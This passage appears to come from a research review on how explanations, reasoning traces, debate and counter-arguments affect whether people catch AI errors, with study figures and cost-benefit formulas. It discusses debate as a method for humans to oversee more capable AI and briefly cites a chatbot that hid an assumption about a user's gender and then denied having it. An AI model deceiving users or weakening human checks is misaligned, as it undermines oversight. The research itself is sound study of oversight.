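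These dilemmas have no right answer, so the ratings don't show whether the tree would help anyone catch an error. Seven of the 16 participants said they read the final response more cautiously with the tree, and seven said they read it less cautiously. One of the less cautious participants explained that, after working through the reasoning, they trusted the response to match their feedback.

### Longer answers make people more confident

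Length alone can also make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, stated only the answer and the model's confidence.

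People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often a person had been more confident in the right one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

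The models' own probabilities, which participants didn't see, ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' longer explanations didn't convey it.

These were explanations of finished answers from older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), and even the long ones were much shorter than many raw traces. A trace could affect people differently because it may contain false starts and doubts that a polished explanation leaves out. The closest test is Palod and colleagues' comparison of full traces with summaries. People accepted more right answers with the full trace (75% compared with 66%) and slightly more wrong ones (54% compared with 51%), but both differences could easily be due to chance.

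## Do opposing arguments or alternative answers help more than a one-sided case?

Opposing arguments generally help people reject more wrong answers than a one-sided case does, but they also make people less likely to accept right ones. Lists of alternative answers have been less helpful. In the largest study, people who saw a model's top three answers did worse on the questions the model got wrong than people who had no help.

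A one-sided explanation can make a wrong answer convincing. A reader who also sees the case against the answer, or another answer with its own reasons, can compare the two and so should defer less to the AI.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, turned this idea into a proposal by comparing two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which option is best and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never gives you an answer. When Miller polled more than 100 people at a talk, only three preferred Bluster.

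Most AI advice recommends one option and gives reasons for it, and Miller argues that this makes people fixate on that option. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", gives evidence for and against each option and doesn't have to recommend one. The person decides which options to examine.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor picks one to look at. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the tool lists supporting evidence, such as scarring and occasional bleeding, and opposing evidence, such as an asymmetric shape and itchiness. The doctor can then view the evidence for and against melanoma.

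Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. An AI that only defends its own answer doesn't help people do this.

Miller recommends the approach only for important decisions that leave people time to explore, and doubts it would reduce cognitive load. People who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that decision makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

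### A test with house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. Software scored how strongly each of six features, such as the house's age, counted for or against a price band:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price band) ÷ P(feature | the other bands)]

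Suppose 30% of expensive houses are new, but only 10% of the others are. The ratio is three, so its logarithm is positive and newness counts towards the "high" band. A feature with a ratio below one has a negative logarithm and counts against that band.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 |
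| The same evidence, without the answer | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 |
| Evidence on all three prices, without the answer | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 |

Agreement with wrong answers fell by about 20 points when people couldn't see the AI's answer, whether they had evidence on one price or on all three. Withholding the AI's answer, rather than showing the alternatives, therefore seems to have reduced over-reliance. Evidence on all three prices mainly helped people reach the answers the AI had got right, probably because evidence on a single unnamed price is hard to interpret.

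Compared with the usual recommendation, Miller's approach cut over-reliance by 20.6 points and raised under-reliance by 6.6 points. With half the AI's answers wrong, that is a good trade. If r is the share of answers the AI gets right, the two effects cancel out when:

20.6 × (1 − r) = 6.6 × r

This gives r ≈ 0.76. If the AI were more accurate and people's behaviour stayed the same, the extra rejections of right answers would outnumber the extra errors caught.

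The evidence could also be misleading. For one expensive house, it pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone in a follow-up experiment chose medium. The same model produced the scores and the hidden answer, so a person who adds up the scores will usually arrive at that answer, even when it is wrong.

### Three candidate answers

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions in eight datasets. Many questions resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people working alone, and among three people using each of two kinds of AI help.

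One kind of assistance showed people up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and left out the model's confidence so that people wouldn't just pick the one with the highest confidence. The other kind split the question into subtasks. Gemini 3 Flash filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could edit those and had to do the rest themselves.

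| Kind of help | Accuracy where the model was wrong, without and with help | Change where the model was right | Overall accuracy, without and with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

With three candidates, overall accuracy barely moved because the gain on Sonnet's right answers nearly offset the loss on its wrong ones. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the change in percentage points was:

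0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8

The effects also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about bias, but showing three candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't establish causal effects. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no records showing that they assigned people at random. The Sonnet and Gemini answers that define "right" and "wrong" in the table also came from separate runs. On two datasets, including the factual questions, the models could search the web in those runs but the assistants couldn't, so the candidates may often not have included the right answer. Because no group saw just one recommendation, the study can't show whether three candidates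 are better or worse than one.

Even when the list included the right answer, people seldom chose it if Sonnet's top candidate was wrong. Among people who picked a listed candidate in these cases, only 11% chose the right one on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. These questions have only two possible answers, so people had a rationale for each side.

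The wording of the rationales may explain why people ended up with the model's favourite answer even though they couldn't see its ranking. In one conversation, a chatbot told a user that their demographic group was statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people working alone correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's rationale for "not deceptive" stated plainly that the chatbot had told the truth, while its rationale for the right answer began "one could argue". Two of the three people who read both rationales chose "not deceptive". A model may write a weaker argument for an answer it ranks lower.

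The subtasks had a different weakness. Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks for questions about cultural knowledge, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

### Debates between two AIs

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each model tries to win, so neither answer is argued half-heartedly. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

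Early experiments used human debaters as stand-ins for AI and were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Then 194 crowd workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had short quotations selected by the writers. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not clearly help.

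One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They chose the 16 best judges from a trial and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% with the arguments added and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

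One of their examples shows that rebuttals may not settle a question, because a skilled writer can attack a true answer as well as a false one. Judges had to say whether an alien ship's main concern was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line about the masters' displeasure if the passengers arrived damaged. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but the writer rebutting the right answer called it "deceptive" for leaving out the masters' ill intent.

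More recent experiments with AI debaters have had better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. They gave a first answer, questioned either two debaters or a single adviser over three rounds, and answered again. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the adviser, with reference sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser.

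The adviser argued for a side picked at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The published counts show how much that matters. People gave the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for it, but in only about 37% when the adviser argued against it. With debate, they were right 70.1% of the time. If the adviser were right in a share r of cases and people reacted to it in the same way, the two formats would give equal accuracy when:

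83.9 × r + 37.4 × (1 − r) = 70.1

This gives r ≈ 0.70, so a single adviser that is right more than about 70% of the time would produce higher average accuracy than debate. Debate protects people much better when the single adviser would have been wrong. People might also trust a more accurate adviser more, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single adviser on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single adviser.

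The debate group's rise to 57.6% is weak evidence by itself that debate helps. The group started below 50%, so it would have improved to about 50% if everyone had discarded their first answer and guessed at random. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, and at that size 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing (p of about 0.18). Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%. Weighted by their implied sizes, the three groups together rose from about 48% to 59%, which is better evidence that debate helps, though the benefit is modest. Discussing the debate with other people afterwards brought no measurable further improvement.

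### Why it matters whether the judge can read the source

These results may disagree largely because of what the judge could see without the debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a source text and the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

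When judges cannot read the text, they depend on the debaters for every fact. A single adviser can leave out the sentence that contradicts its answer, but an opponent has a reason to quote it. Debate therefore works partly by supplying evidence. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the judges could open the story and already had the best quotations from both sides, so the arguments could add few facts.

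This explanation also fits the newer experiments fairly well. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text, but most participants knew little about the topics, so the debaters could still give them new facts. The explanation is still an inference, because the experiments also differed in their debaters, questions and comparison groups. For example, the stories called for interpretation, and a quotation may settle a disagreement about interpretation less easily than one about facts. A direct test would use the same debates and vary only whether the judge could read the source.

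Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract they have open can check the answer against the clause, while someone who asks about a medical condition may have no source to check it against. If this explanation is right, opposing arguments should help the second person more.

### What the second side costs

An argument against a correct answer gives people a reason to doubt it, as happened with the two-sided arguments in Si and colleagues' experiment and the debates at DeepMind. Among Rahman and colleagues' participants, this lowered accuracy from 84% with an adviser who was right to 70% with a debate.

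However, people gave up fewer of their initially correct answers after a debate than after talking to the single adviser. Depending on how confident they had been, they abandoned 12% to 20% after a debate and 27% to 41% after talking to the adviser. An adviser who is often wrong can talk more people out of a correct answer than a debate in which someone also defends that answer.

Presenting two sides also roughly doubles the reading, and rebuttals add more. In the trial for the two-turn experiment, the better judges typically spent 73 seconds on the opening material and 56 on the counter-arguments. They then spent 117 seconds on the story itself, about as long as they had spent on the debate. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment averaged about 11 minutes per claim. Le and colleagues found no increase in time, perhaps because their evidence was a compact set of scores rather than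 prose.

### Showing the other side only when trust is high

A designer could limit these drawbacks by showing the case against an answer only when the reader seems likely to accept it too readily. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, and then learned the correct answer. After each problem, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

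Trust strongly predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These rates exclude cases where the doctor and the AI agreed from the start.

The researchers then showed a supporting explanation when trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation when it was above 8. The counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, without rejecting it. When trust was high, the counter-explanation reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% across the three versions of the experiment and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%.

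Supporting explanations shown at moments of low trust reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, and the top of that range is the paper's headline figure. Counter-explanations shown at moments of high trust reduced it by 19% to 36%. Inappropriate reliance is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, so a 38% reduction doesn't mean 38% fewer bad decisions.

Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them on every problem. In one version with an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop examining counter-explanations closely when they see them every time. A ten-second pause with no new information, given at moments of high trust, also reduced inappropriate reliance, so part of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from making people stop and think.

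Each group had only 30 lay people or 20 doctors, and most of the tests used a simulated AI. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, over-reliance when trust was high was 42.4% with the adaptive explanations and 56.4% without them. The explanations may also have changed how much people trusted the AI later, so the moments of high trust in the two groups may not be fully comparable.

The method also requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the system. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction record, such as how often the AI had recently been right, but none reliably identified when trust was high or low. A product would have to keep asking users to rate their trust, often without their knowing whether its earlier answers were right.

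## When is checking an answer worth the effort?

Checking an answer is worth the effort when the benefit of catching likely errors outweighs the reading time and the harm of wrongly rejecting right answers. Experiments with mazes suggest that people respond to this tradeoff and accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task. But many explanations don't make checking that easy, and as AI systems get more accurate, each check prevents fewer errors.

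### Deferring, checking or doing the task yourself

Someone who gets an answer from an AI can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, often without realizing it. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort, but the answer may be wrong. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

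This could be why explanations so often fail. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the product reviews were so easy to classify that highlights saved little work in checking, and the arguments about the law school questions were too complicated to make checking much easier.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments in which a total of 731 online workers solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one was real. In most of the experiments the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in trial runs. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

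The paper reports regression coefficients that, judging by their size, appear to be on a log-odds scale. The last column of the table converts them into odds ratios, meaning the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the first condition named divided by the odds in the second.

| Comparison | People | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or easy maze, exit only | 85 | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
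| Exit only or drawn route, easy maze | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| Exit only or drawn route, medium maze | 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| Exit only or drawn route, hard maze | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Written or drawn route, medium maze | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Written or drawn route, hard maze | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents, hard maze | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

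An odds ratio of 5.7 is a large effect. If someone had a 20% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer with the drawn route, they would have about a 59% chance without it.

On a hard maze, following a drawn route takes far less work than searching for one. A written route ("left, up, right") contains the same information but is much harder to follow, and people who had one accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no route. Both the drawn route and a higher bonus for correct answers reduced over-reliance. In the experiment that tested the bonus, the drawn route had the larger effect, with an odds ratio of about 12.

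In the fifth experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze that showed only the AI's suggested exit and earning fewer credits for one that also explained the route. They gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn route than for a written one, and about 17 more for a drawn route on a medium maze than on an easy one. People seem to value explanations that save work, but they may have wanted to finish sooner rather than to check the AI.

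The evidence that a drawn route makes no difference on easy mazes is weak. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.2 to 8.8, which includes the effect found on hard mazes. Different people solved the easy and hard mazes, and the researchers analysed the two groups separately, so they didn't directly test whether the route helped more on hard mazes. They also recruited the people with written routes later, instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time.

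In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer. People apparently don't follow an AI when they can see that it is wrong. But software that can detect an illegal move could often correct the answer itself, so a real product could rarely show such a clear warning.

Mazes are also unlike most of the questions people ask chatbots. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in the passage. They stopped both studies early because the effects didn't appear to be large. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text, so checking may have taken little effort even without highlights. That would fit the theory, but its main support still comes from mazes.

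Making checking easier doesn't always make it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of an AI agent that uses a computer. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

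### Can the reader verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Showing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. The explanation also doesn't have to match the model's real computation, as long as the reader can use it to check the answer.

They classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI did better together than either did alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't allow verification and never clearly produced complementary performance. Three of those 24 did show complementary performance, but it also occurred without the explanation.

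The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. Their classification is also debatable. They count Bansal and colleagues' arguments about law school questions as unverifiable, yet Cohen and colleagues later found that a language model's explanations helped people catch errors on the same kind of question. Whether people can verify an answer seems to depend on the explanation and the reader as well as the task.

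A path drawn through a maze is the clearest example of a verifiable explanation. Finding a way through may take a long search, but checking a drawn path takes only as long as following the line. Fok and Weld compare mazes to NP-complete problems in computer science, which seem to take very long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. If the drawn path crosses a wall, that path fails, but another path to the same exit may exist. The explanation also has to fit the question. Fok and Weld expect that people asked which of three exits is nearest would need to see the shortest path to all three.

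A quotation can be just as conclusive. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and shows a sentence from a trusted source confirming it, the reader can accept the answer without knowing anything about Einstein. But the quotation must contain the deciding fact, and the passage about Alicia Vikander's film did not.

A feature-importance chart shows how strongly each part of the input affected the AI's output. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are plausible reasons for the wrong answer. Sometimes a chart exposes an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Even then the diagnosis could be right, so the doctor still has to examine the scan from scratch.

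Clinical predictions are even harder to verify. Suppose an AI predicts that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its explanation cites a fast pulse and a high temperature. A doctor can confirm both readings, but patients with the same readings may have different outcomes, so no explanation based on them can show whether the prediction is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Their request was sensible because a tool's track record can help a doctor decide how far to rely on a prediction that nobody can check in advance.

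Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested highlighted words with 200 people who judged professions from short biographies. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. Highlights reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as the biographies got harder (p = 0.039 for the change). The differences within the easy, medium and hard groups were not significant on their own, so the evidence is modest.

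This is consistent with the maze experiments, where explanations helped on the hard tasks, because the two tasks are hard in different ways. A hard maze takes a lot of effort but has one clear answer, while a hard biography takes no more effort than an easy one but leaves the reader unsure between, say, a teacher and a professor. An explanation can save someone the effort of searching a maze, but it can't help much if the reader can't tell whether it supports the right answer.

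### When a check pays for itself

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the costs and benefits without combining them in a formula. For extra material shown with an answer, one can write the condition for reading it as:

p × g × L > C + (1 − p) × f × M

- p is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong.
- g is the gain in the error-catch rate from reading the material.
- L is the loss from an uncaught error.
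- C is the cost of reading.
- f is the increase in the share of right answers that the reader rejects.
- M is the loss from rejecting a right answer.

Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggests that g is 14 percentage points. Their AI was wrong on about 24% of questions before they selected which ones to show. At that error rate, reading the material prevents about 3.4 errors per 100 answers (0.24 × 0.14 × 100). At an error rate of 2%, it prevents about 0.3 per 100.

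The table adds a reading time of 30 seconds per answer and values the reader's time at $30 an hour. Both figures are assumptions.

| | 24% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors averted per 100 answers | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Answers read per error averted | 30 | 357 |
| Reading time per error averted | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| Smallest loss per error that justifies reading | $7 | $89 |

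The last row assumes that reading doesn't make people reject more right answers. At a 2% error rate, reading background for a pub quiz would be a waste of time, but three hours of reading to prevent one wrong drug dose could be well worth it.

Wrongful rejections matter more as the AI improves, because there are more right answers to reject. If rejecting a right answer costs as much as accepting a wrong one, and reading takes no time, the benefit disappears when:

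f = p × g ÷ (1 − p)

This is 4.4 percentage points at a 24% error rate but only 0.3 points at 2%. Goyal and colleagues found no drop in how often people accepted right answers, but their experiment was far too small to detect a change of 0.3 points. Someone who rejects a right answer may just look it up, which is much less harmful than a serious error.

The 14-point gain is also uncertain. The data are compatible with a gain as small as three points, which would make the reading time per error avoided almost five times as long.

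People can save time by reading the extra material only for doubtful answers. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, and a warning flags 10% of its answers, including half the errors. The error rate among flagged answers is then 10%, and the reading time per error averted falls from three hours to about 36 minutes. But nobody checks the other half of the errors.

The person who would have to check an answer may not be the one who suffers if it is wrong. In the first maze experiment, workers got $4 for about 20 minutes whether or not their answers were right, so they could accept the AI's suggestion and finish sooner without losing any pay. If a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, the patient bears most of the harm. Skipping the check may therefore be reasonable for the person who would do it but unreasonable once the harm to others is counted.

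### What changes when errors are rare

The calculation for a 2% error rate assumed that people would still gain 14 points from reading. They would probably gain less, because even a careful reader should need stronger evidence to reject an answer when errors are rare. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, rejecting is the better choice only when the evidence the reader has noticed is more than (1 − p) ÷ p times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one, where p is the error rate.

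This threshold is about 3 for a weaker AI with a 24% error rate and 49 for a stronger one with a 2% error rate. If an odd phrase were five times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, it would justify rejecting an answer from the weaker AI but not from the stronger one. A reader with the same skill and attention would therefore miss a larger share of the stronger AI's errors.

People's behaviour changes in a similar way in visual search experiments, where they look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

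Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that none was present, an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

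The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Chatbot users often don't learn whether an answer was right, so their bias towards accepting answers may grow less than the bias towards answering "absent" did in those experiments. Checking a written argument also differs from scanning a picture, so these percentages don't apply directly to AI advice.

Training people on more frequent errors may help them catch rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms.

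Accurate AI can also lead people to put in less effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs. Big Think reports that recruiters with a higher-quality AI spent less time on each CV, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with a lower-quality one. The extra errors they accepted seem to have outweighed the benefit of better advice.

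Employers could pay people to stay alert, but the formula implies that the reward for catching each error would have to rise as errors became rarer. Pay may also not be enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an automated system can erode the skills people need for the rare cases when they must step in.

### Do people get careless over a long series?

If people become careless after many similar judgments, experiments may exaggerate everyday over-reliance. Bansal and colleagues, for example, had participants classify 50 reviews each. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become careless in this way by having 47 participants each judge professions from 50 biographies. They included one wrong AI answer in every block of five biographies so they could track over-reliance through the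 series.

In three of the four groups, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. Among people who did everything in one session, the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Practice may explain some of the extra speed, but it wouldn't explain why people accepted more wrong answers. They may have grown tired or come to trust the AI more.

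Other participants did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks, but this did not clearly reduce over-reliance. It fell slightly in the group without explanations and rose in the group with them. With about 12 people per group, this difference may be due to chance. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have been as annoying as a long series of blocks.

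Divided attention, as well as tiredness, may make people careless. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who checks chatbot answers while doing other work may therefore become complacent even if they check only a few.

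### Saving effort or following a habit?

The main alternative to the cost-benefit account is that over-reliance comes from bias or habit. People may anchor on the first answer they see, or treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. If so, they accept wrong answers even when checking would be worth the effort.

Rewards can help separate these accounts, because someone who is saving effort should check more when more money depends on the answer. Rewards reduce the problem but don't remove it. The maze workers accepted fewer wrong answers with the larger bonus. But in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, even with a substantial bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse than people working alone on the questions the AI got wrong. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that higher rewards for rare targets helped people find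 them, but that how often a target appeared mattered more than the reward.

The comparison between drawn and written routes is weaker evidence than it seems. People may have caught more errors with the drawn route because they saw that checking would be easy and chose to do it, but they may also have noticed a line through a wall without intending to check.

Some explanations increase over-reliance, which is hard to attribute to people saving effort. A reader who finds an explanation too much work to check could ignore it and would then accept as many wrong answers as before. Yet in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, explanations made people accept more wrong answers. Treating an explanation as a sign that the AI is right could still be reasonable if better answers usually come with better explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which explanations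 with no useful information raised trust almost as much as real ones, which looks more like a bias.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found that the AI's wrong suggestions swayed people even on the easiest biographies. Most people could judge these correctly without help, so checking should have taken little effort beyond reading the text. But participants earned only a one-penny bonus per correct answer, and some may not have read carefully.

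People may also miss errors because their attention drifts, even if they haven't decided to save effort. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether people had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the letter was rare. The researchers couldn't assign people to let their minds wander, so the study doesn't prove that mind wandering caused the misses.

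Hiding the AI's answer reduced over-reliance in Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, but this doesn't settle the question either, because hiding the answer both prevents people from anchoring on it and removes the easy option of accepting it.

A better test would put the material needed for checking behind a button, and vary both how often the AI is wrong and how much a mistake matters. People who are sensibly saving effort should open the material more often when either increases, whereas people who accept answers out of habit would open it about equally often in every condition.

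## When does extra material overload the reader?

Extra material overloads readers when they have to hold more in mind at once than working memory allows. More detail can make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes, but few experiments have shown that overload is the reason. The best evidence comes from experiments on apartment prices, where people who saw a model's formula corrected its largest errors less than people who saw only its estimates. The researchers inferred overload from this result but didn't measure it.

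### Cognitive load theory

The educational psychologist John Sweller set out cognitive load theory in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) to explain why students can solve many problems without learning much from them. A student who works backwards from the goal has to keep in mind the goal, the current position, the gap between them and the steps that might close it. This leaves little capacity for learning general patterns, and knowing such patterns is the main thing that separates experts from novices.

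The theory is based on the limits of working memory, which holds the information a person is using. It can handle only a few new items at once (a common estimate is four). Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas explain in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (2019) that these limits largely disappear for material a person already knows well. A fluent reader of English takes in a long word as one item, whereas someone still learning the alphabet has to assemble it from many unfamiliar shapes. Load therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, so a word count can't measure it.

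Sweller and colleagues distinguish two main sources of load:

- Intrinsic load comes from the task itself. It rises with the number of pieces of information that a person must consider together because each affects the others.
- Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented and what people have to do to use it.

To reject "Alicia Vikander" as the answer to the question about the non-Swedish actress in "The Light Between Oceans", a reader has to combine the condition in the question with the fact that Vikander is Swedish. This intrinsic load is small. If her nationality appears only in the fourth paragraph of a biography in another window, the reader also has to search for it and remember why it matters. A designer can remove this extraneous load without leaving out anything the reader needs.

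*The Cognitive Basis for the Split-Attention Effect* (Pouw, Rop and colleagues, 2019) defines the effect as people learning less from a text and a picture that refer to each other when the two are apart than when they are combined. People also learn less when a display repeats what they already have, because they must read the repetition to find out that it adds nothing. This is called the redundancy effect. An AI fact-checker could cause both problems if it cites quotations by number, puts them further down the page and also paraphrases them.

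The evidence that memory limits cause these effects is weaker than the evidence that layout affects learning. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many early experiments didn't measure load. Instead, researchers designed teaching materials from the theory and counted better learning as support for it. But a combined layout could also help for a simpler reason, such as making people less likely to overlook half the material. Zhang (2024), in *Does Presentation Size of Instructional Materials Influence the Split-Attention Effect?*, cites a meta-analysis in which most studies that measured load could not confirm that separated materials increased it.

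The theory is also about learning, which builds up over time, whereas someone checking an AI's answer needs to get one judgment right. Designers have good reasons, based on the theory, to keep related facts together and cut repetition, but they can't use it to work out how much text will make a reader miss an error.

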